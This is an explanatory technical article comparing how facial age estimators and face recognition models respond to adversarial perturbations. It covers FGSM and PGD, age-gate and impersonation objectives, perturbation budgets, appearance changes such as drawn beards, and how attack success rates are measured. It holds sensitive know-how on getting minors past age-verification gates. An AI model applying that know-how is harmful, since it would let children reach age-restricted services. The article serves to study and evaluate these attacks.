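# Adversarial Robustness of Facial Age Estimators Compared with Face Recognition Models

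## What do the two kinds of model compute, and what is an adversarial perturbation?

A facial age estimator takes an image of a face and returns a predicted age or age group. A face recognition model takes an image of a face and returns a vector of numbers, called an embedding, which software uses to decide whose face it is. Small deliberate changes to an image can cause errors in both. It is hard to say which is more vulnerable, because no published experiment seems to have attacked both with the same faces, method and size of change. Any comparison therefore has to draw on separate studies with different set-ups.

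Suppose a 15-year-old takes a selfie and an app runs two checks on it. The first is an age gate, which admits a person if their predicted age is at least a set threshold, here 18. The second is face verification, in which software compares the selfie with the account's photo on file and decides whether both show the same person. In *FATE*, a slide deck on the US government's tests of face software, Hanaoka (2025) phrases the two questions as "How old? Old enough?" and "Same person or not?" Altering the selfie could change the result of either check without affecting the other, for example by raising the predicted age to 18 or above while the face still matches the photo on file.

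According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), age estimation may control access to alcohol purchases and mature content online, and laws inside and outside the United States now provide for age checks on social media chat rooms and certain products. The specification for NIST's age estimation and verification tests, *Age Estimation And Verification (AEV) Application Programming Interface (API)* (Hanaoka, Ngan and Grother, 2025), lists 13, 16, 18, 21 and 25 as the age thresholds of interest. Legislation often leaves the method open, according to the specification. A service can estimate age from the face or match the face to an identity document that carries a date of birth, in which case the age check uses a recognition model.

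### The shared front end

Age estimators and face recognition models prepare an image in the same way. A detector finds the face and marks a few landmarks on it, an alignment step uses them to rotate, centre and scale the face, and the resulting crop goes into a deep neural network. The core network can also be much the same in both. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*, Paplhám and Franc (2023) fed 256 × 256 pixel crops to a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers. In *ArcFace*, which introduced a widely used way of training recognition models, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) used five facial points to cut 112 × 112 crops and fed them to ResNets of 50 or 100 layers.

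The two kinds of model use different crops of the face. Age estimation benefits greatly from fine detail. On one dataset of everyday photos, Paplhám and Franc found that the average error fell from 11.3 years at 64 × 64 pixels to 4.5 years at 256 × 256. Showing the whole head also worked better than a tighter crop on most of their datasets. The ArcFace crop has less than a fifth as many pixels as their age crop. An alteration to the original selfie is therefore cropped and resized differently for each network, which is one reason why a change that works on one model may reach the other in a different form.

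### From a face to an age

The simplest age estimator is a regression model. Its last layer outputs one number, and training penalises the distance between that number and the true age.

A second design treats each year of age as a class. The network gives a probability to every class, and the estimate is the expected value, the sum of all ages weighted by their probabilities:

ŷ = Σₖ p̂ₖ lₖ

Here lₖ is the k-th age and p̂ₖ is the probability the network assigns to it. The best-known example is DEX (Deep EXpectation), which has 101 classes.

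Plain classification has an odd feature for a quantity like age: in training, calling a 25-year-old 26 costs as much as calling her 70. Gao, Xing and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Label Distribution Learning With Label Ambiguity*, dealt with this by replacing the single correct age with a distribution. In its usual form the target for a 25-year-old is a bell curve centred on 25, with a good deal of weight on 24 and 26 too:

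pₖ = (1 / (σ√(2π))) · exp(−(lₖ − y)² / (2σ²))

where y is the true age and σ sets the width of the curve. Training then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / p̂ₖ), which reaches zero when the predicted curve equals the target curve. A later version, by Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Expectation of Label Distribution for Facial Age and Attractiveness Estimation*, adds a penalty on |ŷ − y|, because the earlier one trained on the shape of the curve while researchers judged it on the final number. They also showed that ordinal methods, which ask a run of yes-or-no questions ("older than 20?", "older than 21?"), amount to learning the cumulative form of the same curve.

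The newest age estimators are general vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and output text. The user asks for the person's age and takes the integer from the output.

The choice of output matters less for accuracy than the literature long claimed. Paplhám and Franc held the network, data and preprocessing fixed and changed only the output layer and the training loss. A few specialised losses did significantly better than ordinary classification when the network wasn't pretrained, but none did once it had been pretrained on a large image collection. The comparison used clean images, so it doesn't show whether the designs are equally easy to attack.

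The last step, which turns the probabilities into a single age, may well matter there. Paplhám and Franc used the age with the smallest expected absolute error, which is the median of the distribution, rather than the mean. If a network gives a child's face a 60% chance of being 11 and a 40% chance of being 18, the mean is 13.8 and the median is 11. An age gate set at 13 would therefore admit the child if it used the mean and refuse if it used the median, for the same network output. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from 11 to 18 raises the mean by 0.7 years. The median stays at 11 until the probability of 18 passes 50%, then jumps to 18.

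With an estimate in hand the gate is a single comparison. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, write f(x) for the predicted age of image x and τ (tau) for the threshold:

admit if f(x) ≥ τ

They set τ at 13, the minimum age on Instagram and Facebook.

The usual measure of how good f is goes by the name of mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance in years between predicted and true age over N images:

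MAE = (1/N) Σᵢ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

In *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery* (February 2026), Ren, Shen and colleagues tested 34 publicly available models on 1,100 images from eight datasets. The twelve vision-language models had an average error of 5.65 years, compared with 9.88 years for the 22 specialised models. The best vision-language model was Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with an average error of 4.32 years, and the best specialised model was MiVOLO, a transformer network, with 5.10 years.

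MAE figures are hard to compare between studies. On the UTKFace dataset, Ren and colleagues measured an MAE of 5.07 for MiVOLO, while Sarridis and colleagues measured 3.8 using only faces aged 6 to 20 and running the model in a face-only mode. MAE is also a poor guide to how well an age gate works, because only errors that cross the age threshold change the gate's decision. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, Seed-1.6 had a worse MAE than Gemini 3 Flash Preview (5.45 against 4.32) but misclassified fewer minors as adults at the 18-year threshold (16.3% against 19.2%). The published percentages fit a sample of only about a hundred minors, so the difference between these two models may be noise, but DEX's rate of 60.6% is too far above theirs to be noise. Many age gates built on off-the-shelf models would fail often even without an attacker, so any attack result should be compared with that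 baseline.

### From a face to a match

A recognition model represents each face as a vector, called an embedding, rather than a single number. ArcFace turns each face into 512 numbers and scales the resulting vector to a fixed length, so every face becomes a point on a sphere and only the vector's direction carries information. During training, the network sorts photos into tens of thousands of known identities, each with its own centre on the sphere. Deng and colleagues add a fixed margin to the angle between a photo and its correct centre before computing the loss. This makes the task harder, so the network learns to place photos of one person closer together and photos of different people further apart. After training, they discard the sorting layer and keep only the embedding, so the model can handle people who never appeared in the training data.

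To verify a face, the software computes the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. The rule has the same shape as the age gate's:

accept the match if s(a, b) ≥ t

The threshold t comes from somewhere quite different, however. A τ of 13 or 18 has a meaning in law or in a platform's terms before anyone has built a model. A cosine of, say, 0.4 means nothing in itself, and means different things in different models. The operator therefore starts from a tolerable false match rate (FMR), the share of different-person comparisons that the system wrongly accepts, runs a great many such comparisons, and picks the t that yields that share. The targets can be very strict: ROC (2025), an American vendor, reports its standing in NIST's border tests at an FMR of 1 in 1,000,000. Strictness has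 a price in the false non-match rate, which Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* defines as the probability that the system fails to match two images of the same person. Raising t lowers the first rate and raises the second. (Ren and colleagues also use the abbreviation FMR, but for "false minor rate", the share of adults taken for minors.)

### Adversarial perturbations

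An adversarial perturbation is a change deliberately made to a model's input to cause an error. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, a survey by Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), describes an attacker who adds a small vector n to the image x, looking for the smallest n that changes the model's answer. Many experiments instead fix the maximum size of n, called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon), and measure how much error a perturbation within that budget can cause. A budget of 2/255 means that each red, green and blue value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 2. Other studies limit the length of n (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and a budget of one kind does not convert directly into the other.

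How the attacker finds n depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute exactly how the output responds to every pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, but may be able to submit images and see the outputs, or can build a perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target, which is called transfer. According to Vakhshiteh and colleagues, transfer is easier between models that share an architecture but differ in training data than between models with different architectures.

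The plainest white-box method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, l))

J is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on image x with correct label l, and θ stands for the model's weights. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry per pixel value. The entry's sign shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss, and its size shows how steeply. FGSM uses only the sign and moves every value by the full ε. The method works because an image has so many values. A 112 × 112 colour crop has 37,632, and the loss rises by approximately ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, so changes too faint to see individually can add up to a large effect. The formula is not specific to faces. For an age estimator, J can be the error in years, and for a recognition model it can depend on the cosine similarity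 to another photo.

The weak point of FGSM is that the gradient holds only near the starting image, and a full step of ε may overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step in smaller pieces and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, l)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π pulls back any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original image or outside the valid brightness range. With ε at 8/255 and α at 2/255, a pixel value that keeps moving in the same direction reaches its limit after four steps, but later steps can still improve other values or move that one back. The method is called descent even though this version increases the loss, because the same goal can be written as maximizing the loss or minimizing its negative. PGD is normally a stronger attack than FGSM at the same ε, so withstanding FGSM alone is weak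 evidence that a model is robust.

### Noise and drawn moustaches

People also use the word "adversarial" for changes that involve no gradient. Vakhshiteh and colleagues define an adversarial attack as a fine alteration that is almost imperceptible to the eye, but their abstract also includes changes that are "perceptible but natural-looking". A child who draws stubble on his chin before the selfie is also trying to make a model err, but he knows nothing about the model and has optimised nothing against it.

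An optimised perturbation is one found by using a model's gradients or by querying it. An appearance change is a visible alteration, such as makeup or a drawn beard, made without such a search. Optimised perturbations can also be visible. Sarridis and colleagues recount how Sharif and colleagues fooled recognition systems with printed eyeglass frames, and how Komkov and Petiushko did so with a pattern on a hat. In both cases, an algorithm computed the pattern against a recognition model. The beard stubble, moustaches, lipstick and eye makeup that Sarridis and colleagues overlay on children's photos are appearance changes, because the same drawing routine places them by facial landmarks whichever age estimator is being tested. The same study repeats the test with photorealistic beards from an image generator, which are still appearance changes despite their realism.

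An optimised perturbation tests how badly a model can fail when an attacker searches for a failure within a budget. A high success rate may reveal little about what a teenager with a phone can do. An appearance change tests whether the model relies on an easily faked cue that goes with adulthood in its training photos. A model could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, so a robustness figure means little unless the reader knows which kind of alteration was used.

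## How does attacking an age estimate differ from attacking an identity match?

An attacker optimises a perturbation by trying to raise or lower a quantity called the objective. The objective is the predicted age for an age estimator and the similarity between two embeddings for a face recognition model, so an attack on face recognition always involves a second face.

In the table, δ is the perturbation, f is the age estimator, g is the network that turns an image into an embedding, and s is cosine similarity. The attacker's photo is x, the photo on file for the attacker's own account is r, and a photo of another person is v. In every row, each entry of δ is at most ε in absolute value.

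| Attack | What the attacker pushes | Success condition | Second photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the age | f(x + δ), upwards | No fixed line, or a minimum rise | None |
| Passing the age gate | f(x + δ), upwards | f(x + δ) ≥ τ | None |
| Dodging | s(g(x + δ), g(r)), downwards | s < t | The attacker's own |
| Impersonation | s(g(x + δ), g(v)), upwards | s ≥ t | The other person's |

An adult who wanted to enter a service for children would push f downwards instead.

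An attack on an age estimator can be judged by how much it raises the estimate or by whether the estimate passes an age gate, and these criteria can disagree. A perturbation that moves an estimate from 15 to 17.9 adds nearly three years but fails to pass a gate set at 18, while one that moves it from 17.9 to 18 adds only 0.1 years and passes. Researchers who attack regression models have used both criteria. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019), which studies models that predict a number from recordings of brain activity, counts an attack as successful if the output rises by at least a set amount. Close to 100% of the attacks met that condition.

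Levin, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Computer Vision into Inferring the Wrong Body Mass Index*, used a target range. Their victim was a network that estimates body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) from a photo of a face, and they had insurance fraud in mind. They wanted the estimate to land between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, so they minimised its squared distance from the middle of the range:

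(f(x + δ) − (L + U)/2)²

The search stopped once the altered image, with pixel values rounded to whole brightness levels, gave an estimate inside the range. An age gate poses the same problem without an upper limit, since any estimate of 18 or over passes.

### Using the order of ages

The usual categories of attacks on classifiers, untargeted and targeted, don't suit age estimation well. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, so getting a 15-year-old classified as 16 would count, even though it gains him nothing. A targeted attack requires one particular label, such as 34, even when 33 would work just as well.

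In *Angriffe gegen Neuronale Netzwerke*, a diploma thesis from Vienna, Matak (2019) proposed a semi-targeted attack, which succeeds if the model outputs any label outside a chosen group. He gives the example of a minor whom a model classes as 55 or 65. Either error could give the minor access to the same age-restricted content. The idea applies wherever labels have an order or fall into clusters. For an age gate at 18, the chosen group is every age from 0 to 17.

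With a model that gives a probability p̂ₖ to each age lₖ, this amounts to raising the total probability of the adult ages:

P(18 or over) = Σ p̂ₖ, summed over all k with lₖ ≥ 18

If the age estimator reports the median, the gate opens once the total probability on adult ages passes one half, however it is spread among them. If it reports the mean, the spread matters. A network that puts 95% on age 15 and 5% on age 80 has a median of 15 but a mean of 18.25. An attacker may therefore get past a gate that uses the mean by moving a small amount of probability to a much higher age.

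Matak's own implementation was cruder. He worked in a black-box setting, where he could see only the target's predicted label, and trained a substitute network with four classes: 0–25, 26–50, 51–75 and 76–99 years. He then altered images until the substitute chose a wrong class, and tried them on the target. He used only four classes because earlier work had found that attacks aiming for any wrong class transfer between models better than attacks aiming for a specific one, and because one step of the standard method ran out of memory when every year had its own class. In his tests, little of the effect on the substitute carried over to the target.

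The bands are a poor fit for an age gate. A 15-year-old and a 20-year-old both fall in the lowest band, so the objective doesn't reward crossing 18, and the attack has to aim for 26 or more. Matak also argues that a wrong band means an error at least as large as the band's width. This is wrong near the edges, because a model that puts a 25-year-old in the 26–50 band may be off by only one year.

The white-box tests used fixed target ages, 90 for anyone under 50 and 10 for everyone else, to maximize the average error. Targets of 0 and 100 had worked less well, probably because they lie at the ends of the age range. That average error is only loosely related to how often minors would get past an age check, since part of it comes from pushing estimates for people 50 and over toward 10.

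### One boundary or a small region

Predicted ages lie on a line, and an attack succeeds if it moves the prediction anywhere on the other side of the threshold τ. ArcFace-type embeddings lie on a sphere in 512 dimensions, and an impersonator has to reach a small cap around one chosen point. The cosine between two random directions in that space is around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.044, so a match threshold of 0.4 is about nine standard deviations above that. Real faces are not random directions, but nearly all of the sphere still lies outside any one person's cap. Dodging is more like the semi-targeted attack on age, because the attacker only has to leave a cap and can do so in whichever direction is easiest.

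This picture doesn't show that impersonation is much harder than passing an age gate. Once the attacker has fixed v, the similarity s(g(x + δ), g(v)) is a single number computed from the image and compared with one threshold, just as f(x + δ) is. The gradient gives the pixel changes that bring the embedding closer to the cap, even from far away. The difficulty of either attack depends on how far the score has to move and how quickly it changes with the pixels. The size of the cap affects only how far the score has to move.

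*Similarity-based Gray-box Adversarial Attack Against Deep Face Recognition* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested impersonation attacks on two recognition models, FaceNet and InsightFace. The attacks targeted 158 people, with ten photos each, by altering photos of other people within a budget of 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or nearly 8/255. When the attacker's guide photo was the same one the system had on file, four of the five attack methods succeeded every time on both models. White-box attacks therefore reliably produced embeddings that the models accepted as a match, even though the range of accepted embeddings may be tiny.

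The cap's size mattered in what Wang and colleagues call the gray-box setting, where the attacker knows the network and has a photo of the target, but not the one on file. On their dissimilarity scale, where 0 means identical, FaceNet accepted a match at 0.2967 or less. Conventional attacks gain nothing by lowering the score further once the system accepts, and their images averaged between 0.2834 and 0.2965, just under the cap. Against the target's nine other photos, these attacks succeeded in 10.6% to 29.1% of comparisons across the two models.

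The new method, SGADV, minimises the dissimilarity itself and continues after acceptance until the score stops improving. On FaceNet, the final dissimilarity averaged 0.0032, almost at the centre of the cap. The success rate against the other nine photos was 98.74% on FaceNet and 93.23% on InsightFace.

Wang and colleagues explain the difference with an upper bound on distance. If the altered image is at distance τ, their match threshold, from the known photo, and the known photo is within τ of the stored one, then the altered image may be up to 2τ from the stored one. Assuming that all distances up to 2τ are equally likely, they estimate the chance of success at about one half. The measured rates were far lower, probably because the two displacements are close to perpendicular in 512 dimensions, which usually makes the combined distance longer than either.

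Altering a photo so that it falls at the centre of the region that counts as a match takes a larger change than getting it just to the edge. Wang and colleagues measured how closely each altered photo resembled its original with a structural similarity index, on which 1 means identical. On FaceNet, Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, scored 0.9986, compared with 0.8551 for SGADV, which aims for the centre.

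The thresholds in this experiment were lenient, corresponding to equal error rates (the point where false matches and false non-matches are equally common) of 1.20% for FaceNet and 6.23% for InsightFace. The cap would be much smaller in a system tuned to one false match in a million. In the gray-box tests, SGADV failed about as often as a genuine second photo of the target would have. Its success rate and the equal error rate add up to 99.94% on FaceNet and 99.46% on InsightFace. A stricter threshold would reject more genuine photos, so it would probably lower SGADV's success rate too.

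To pass an age gate, an attacker only has to push the estimate past a threshold, with no hidden centre to find. An attacker who is unsure of the exact model can aim for 25 instead of 18, since overshooting does no harm. Overshooting can make an attack fail when the target is a range with two ends. In one example from Levin and colleagues, the attack was supposed to lower a BMI estimate from 31.51 into the normal range, 18.7 to 24.9. The estimate landed at 18.76, almost at the bottom of the range, which they attribute to rounding. A slightly larger change would have pushed it below the range.

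### How large does the perturbation have to be?

A first-order approximation makes "how far" and "how quickly" precise. For a small perturbation,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ) δᵢ

With each δᵢ limited to ε, the largest rise comes from the FGSM step and equals ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Call that sum G, and call the distance to the threshold the margin m. The smallest sufficient budget is roughly

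ε ≈ m / G

The same formula holds for a similarity score, with G computed from the gradient of s.

In this invented example, which describes no real model, pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the budget is 2/255. Moving an age estimate from 15 to 18 is a margin of 3 years, so G must be at least 3 ÷ (2/255) = 382.5. Dodging a match by moving the similarity from 0.70 to 0.30 is a margin of 0.40, so G must be at least 51. The first G is in years per unit of brightness and the second is in units of cosine per unit of brightness, so the 7.5-fold difference between them doesn't show that dodging is easier. The two attacks can be compared only by their resulting values of ε.

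Suppose that G is 1,000 for the age estimator and 100 for the recognition model. The 15-year-old then needs an ε of 0.003 (0.77/255) to pass the gate and 0.004 (1.02/255) to dodge, so the age attack is easier. With the same models, a child whose estimate is 11 has a margin of 7 years and needs 0.007 (1.8/255) to pass the gate, so dodging is easier.

A G of 382.5 is small for a whole image. A 256 × 256 colour crop has 196,608 values, so the average absolute gradient would be about 0.002 years. Taking one colour value of one pixel from zero to full brightness would change the estimate by about 17 hours on average.

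The BMI attack shows that gradient sums can be very large in a network that estimates a number from a face. For the photo whose estimate fell from 31.51 to 18.76, no pixel value changed by more than one level out of 255. The length of the perturbation was 312.0, which implies that about 97,000 of the image's 154,587 values moved by one level (312 squared is 97,344). If the response was linear, a fall of 12.75 points for a step of 1/255 corresponds to a gradient sum of about 3,250 BMI points per unit of brightness. This figure can't be applied to current age estimators, because BMI points are not years and the attacked network was AlexNet, a 2012 design.

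The experiment also supports the idea that the margin affects how large a perturbation an attack needs. Levin and colleagues attacked 2,045 photos from corrections facilities and 4,206 from Reddit, once to move every estimate into the normal range and once into an obese range of 30 to 40. Most attacked estimates ended up almost exactly on the nearer edge of the range, and the perturbation grew with how far the estimate had to move. On the corrections photos, the largest change to any pixel value was roughly 5/255. By the same logic, a 17-year-old should need a smaller perturbation than an 11-year-old to pass an age gate at 18, other things being equal.

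That 5/255 is not directly comparable with the nearly 8/255 in the impersonation tests, so the two figures do not show that the number-valued model is easier to fool. Levin and colleagues report the size that their perturbations reached, while Wang and colleagues report the size they allowed. The high structural similarity of the Carlini–Wagner images suggests that much smaller perturbations would often have been enough. The networks, photos and tasks also differ.

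### Where the approximation fails

The formula assumes the model is linear, but a real network's gradient changes as the image changes. This effect shows in the impersonation tests. With the same loss and the same budget of 0.03, FGSM, which takes a single step, succeeded in 53.0% of white-box attempts on FaceNet and 73.1% on InsightFace, while PGD, which recomputes the gradient at each step, succeeded in all of them. The ratio m/G is therefore a rough estimate of the required ε and may be too high or too low.

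The formula fails for dodging when the photo on file is the same image that the attacker is altering. The image's similarity with itself is 1, the maximum, so the gradient there is zero. G is then zero and the formula gives an infinite ε, as if the attack were impossible. But the similarity does fall as the embedding moves, though slowly at first. It is still 0.985 when the embeddings are 10 degrees apart and reaches 0.30 only at about 73 degrees. PGD can avoid a first gradient of exactly zero by starting from a small random perturbation, as SGADV does. Comparing against a different photo of the same person also works, since its similarity is already below 1.

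Age estimators can also have gradients too small to guide an attack. The median of the predicted age distribution changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker would have to target the underlying probabilities instead, such as the total probability of the adult ages. Those gradients can still be small if the classifier is very confident, because probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly respond to small changes in the network's raw scores. Carlini and Wagner's attack avoids this by working on the raw scores directly.

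Pixel values also have limits. A value at full brightness can't go higher, and a stored image normally holds only whole levels. If the estimate is 17.5 and G is 1,000, the formula gives an ε of 0.13/255, which rounding would erase. The attacker would have to change some values by a full level and leave the rest alone, as happened in several of the BMI examples.

### What the attacker needs

To attack an age estimate, an attacker needs their own photo and some access to the model or a substitute for it. Impersonation also requires a picture of the person being impersonated. SGADV needs only one, while A³GN, an earlier method that Wang and colleagues discuss, needs at least five per target. Dodging requires a photo of the attacker, which is easy to get but may not be the one the system has on file.

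One perturbation might also work for many people when the target is an age estimate, because "older" means the same thing for every face, whereas dodging an identity match requires moving each person's embedding away from a different point. The best evidence comes from medical imaging. In *Anatomical context protects deep learning from adversarial perturbations in medical imaging*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked models that predict a person's age from a three-dimensional MRI scan of the brain. Imperceptible noise caused significant errors, and a single perturbation could do this for large batches of scans. A hybrid model that also used anatomical features was much more robust than an ordinary deep network. Brain scans are far more uniform than selfies, so the result may not carry over to faces.

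One attack on age estimates does use a second photo: the boundary attack, which Matak tried on his own age classifier. The attacker starts from an image that the model already places at the desired age, then changes it step by step towards the image that a human viewer is supposed to see, undoing any step that changes the model's estimate. In Matak's example, the model put the starting image at 68, and the finished image looked like a face that the model had put at 4. The method needs no gradients, but it took around 16,000 queries per image, which a service could easily notice. To pass an age gate, an attacker could start from any adult's photo, whereas an impersonator would need a photo that already matches the target.

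The finished image in that example barely kept its label of 68, because the model gave that age only slightly more probability than age 4. Matak's classifier reports the single most likely age. If it had reported the mean, the estimate would have been well below 68.

The advantage of needing no reference face disappears if a service checks age and identity on the same selfie. The 15-year-old must then satisfy two conditions with one perturbation:

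f(x + δ) ≥ τ and s(g(x + δ), g(r)) ≥ t

Pixel changes that raise an attacker's estimated age may also make the image less similar to his own photo, so he has to track both scores. Passing both the age check and the face match takes at least as large a perturbation budget as passing the age check alone.

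## How is attack success measured, and when can two rates be compared?

When researchers attack several hundred selfies, they report the share that get past the age gate. This success rate depends on which faces they count, how they treat faces that the model misjudged before the attack, and where they set the threshold. Studies make these choices differently, so an attack with a 40% success rate in one study may be weaker than an attack with a 30% rate in another.

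### Attacks on age estimates

The increase in mean absolute error (MAE) is the average error on the altered images minus the average error on the originals:

ΔMAE = (1/N) Σᵢ ( |yᵢ − f(x′ᵢ)| − |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| )

Here yᵢ is the true age, xᵢ the original image and x′ᵢ the altered one. This measure does not distinguish overestimates from underestimates. If a model estimates a 15-year-old's age as 12 and an attack raises the estimate to 18, the error is three years before and after the attack. The MAE stays the same, although the child now passes an age gate set at 18.

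Mean age shift keeps the sign and needs no true ages:

shift = (1/N) Σᵢ ( f(x′ᵢ) − f(xᵢ) )

That measure doesn't show how many people pass the age gate. Some studies use a tolerance instead. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025), which tests a detector of adversarial images, set the success boundary for attacks on an age estimator at four years above or below the original estimate. This treats lower and higher estimates alike, although only a higher estimate helps a minor pass the gate.

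Three other measures count the gate's decisions. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of minors whom the model classes as underage:

TNR = (minors with f(x) < τ) / (all minors)

Its fall after an attack gives the net increase in the share of minors admitted. The flip rate, which Sarridis and colleagues report, covers only minors whom the model classed correctly beforehand:

flip rate = (minors with f(x) < τ and f(x′) ≥ τ) / (minors with f(x) < τ)

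Shen, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Teenager Fool an AI?*, introduced the attack conversion rate (ACR). It has the same form, but covers everyone whom the model first predicted to be a minor, including adults:

ACR = (people with f(x) < τ and f(x′) ≥ τ) / (people with f(x) < τ)

In an invented test on 60 minors and 40 adults, the model predicts before the attack that 45 of the minors and 5 of the adults are minors. After the attack, it predicts that 18 of those 45 minors and 4 of those 5 adults are adults. It also predicts that 6 of the 15 minors it had mistaken for adults are minors.

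| Measure | Count | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 18 minors newly admitted | 45 minors first refused | 40% |
| ACR | 22 people newly admitted | 50 people first refused | 44% |
| Newly admitted minors, as a share of all minors | 18 minors | 60 minors | 30% |
| Fall in TNR | 18 − 6 = 12 minors | 60 minors | 20 points |

The share of minors admitted rises from 25% to 45%. A reported "44% attack success" would be accurate under its definition, but four of the 22 successes are adults whom the gate had wrongly refused and now correctly admits.

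Shen and colleagues call ACR "population-agnostic" and directly comparable across studies, because its denominator depends only on the model's own predictions. But the people tested still determine who is counted in that denominator. If the invented test had 400 adults who behaved in the same way, 50 of them would first be classified as minors and 40 of those would flip. The ACR would rise to 58 out of 95, or 61%, while the flip rate stayed at 40%. The flip rate also depends on who is tested, since a test set full of 17-year-olds will give a higher rate than one full of 11-year-olds.

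The denominator of ACR also changes from model to model. Of the 329 people in Shen and colleagues' test set, 168 were minors. MiVOLO predicted 126 minors and DEX only 57, so DEX was already classifying at least 111 of the 168 minors as adults before any attack. ACR is a share of a model's "minor" predictions, so a model that makes few of them can still have a high ACR, contrary to Shen and colleagues' reasoning. Under their strongest attack, DEX had the highest ACR of the eight models, 82.9% (34 of 41 images), compared with 72.8% (67 of 92) for MiVOLO.

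Some success rates leave failed edits out of the denominator. Shen and colleagues altered the photos with a commercial image editor, which failed more often on children. Minors made up 86% of the 22 images missing from their beard test, compared with 51% of the full set. They suggest that this makes their rates conservative. It could instead have made them too high, because the editor may have been most likely to reject the youngest-looking faces, which are also the hardest to make an estimator classify as over 18.

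These differences make it hard to compare results even for the same model. Sarridis and colleagues measured a flip rate of 61.0% for MiVOLO under drawn beard stubble on UTKFace, and Shen and colleagues measured an ACR of 52% under generated beards. But Shen and colleagues used a gate at 18 rather than 13, tested people aged 10 to 21 rather than 6 to 12, made the beards differently and included adults in the denominator, so nobody can tell from the two rates which beard was the stronger attack.

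### Reverse flips

The six minors in the invented test who first passed and then failed are reverse flips. Flip rate and ACR leave them out, but the TNR includes them. If T is the TNR before the attack, F the flip rate, and R the share of previously admitted minors whom the gate now refuses, then

fall in TNR = T·F − (1 − T)·R

In the invented test this is 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 40 = 20 points.

The formula can be used to calculate R from published figures. For MiVOLO on UTKFace, Sarridis and colleagues report a TNR of 80.4% before alteration and a flip rate of 22.4% under drawn eye makeup. Without reverse flips, the TNR would have fallen by 0.804 × 22.4 = 18.0 points, but it fell by 15.3. The 2.7-point difference comes from minors whom the model wrongly admitted without the makeup but refused with it, about 14% of all those it had wrongly admitted.

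Without reverse flips, the formula predicts that beard stubble on the same photos would lower the TNR by 49.0 points. The TNR did fall by 49.0 points, so almost every changed decision favoured the attacker. With a drawn moustache, the flip rate was 0.6% and the TNR rose by 6.3 points, because the model refused about a third of the minors it had previously admitted. The moustache made this model's age check stricter, but the flip rate alone would make it look like only a weak attack.

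### Attacks on face recognition

For recognition models, the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a large benchmark of attacks on face recognition, define it over N pairs of photos, each with an altered photo x′ᵢ and a reference photo rᵢ:

ASR = (1/N) × (number of pairs on which the model's decision is wrong)

The pairs show the same person for dodging and different people for impersonation.

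This denominator includes pairs that the model got wrong before the attack. Those errors barely affect the results for the benchmark's 15 ordinary models, which classified 98.2% to 99.7% of unaltered pairs correctly. But one of the models that Yang and colleagues had trained on perturbed images as a defence classified only 85.0% correctly, so an attack that left every photo unchanged would have a success rate of about 15% against it, averaged over dodging and impersonation.

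Counting wrong answers is easy to confuse with counting changed ones. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) describes its robustness score in words as the share of pairs that get the same answer before and after the perturbation, but its formula uses the share answered correctly after the perturbation. The two shares are equal only when the system makes no errors on clean photos, or when its errors happen to cancel out.

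Impersonation also has a baseline above zero, because a zero-effort impostor, who alters nothing, will sometimes match by chance. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) gives the upper limit on that impostor's success rate as roughly the number of tries times the false match rate (FMR). With five tries at an FMR of 1%, the limit is about 5%. An impersonation rate of 6% would then be little evidence that an attack works, but at an FMR of one in a million it would be a serious concern.

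### Why the match threshold must be reported

Raising the match threshold t makes dodging easier and impersonation harder. *How Private is Private?* (2026), which compares ways to hide a face from recognition software, set its thresholds using three million pairs of different people. The same set of images, altered by an optimised-noise method called TI-DIM, escaped a match with their originals in 85.9% of cases at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 100, 93.5% at 1 in 1,000 and 97.1% at 1 in 10,000. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) found that an earlier impersonation attack, which had some success at moderate thresholds, succeeded at most 0.60% of the time at a strict one.

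Researchers choose the threshold t in several ways. Yang and colleagues used the value that gave each model its best accuracy on a standard dataset, equivalent to cosines of about 0.16 to 0.46. *A Multi-task Adversarial Attack Against Face Authentication* (2024) set t at the equal error rate, as Wang and colleagues did. For commercial systems, *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) used the vendors' own thresholds. Each choice is defensible, but the resulting success rates are not directly comparable.

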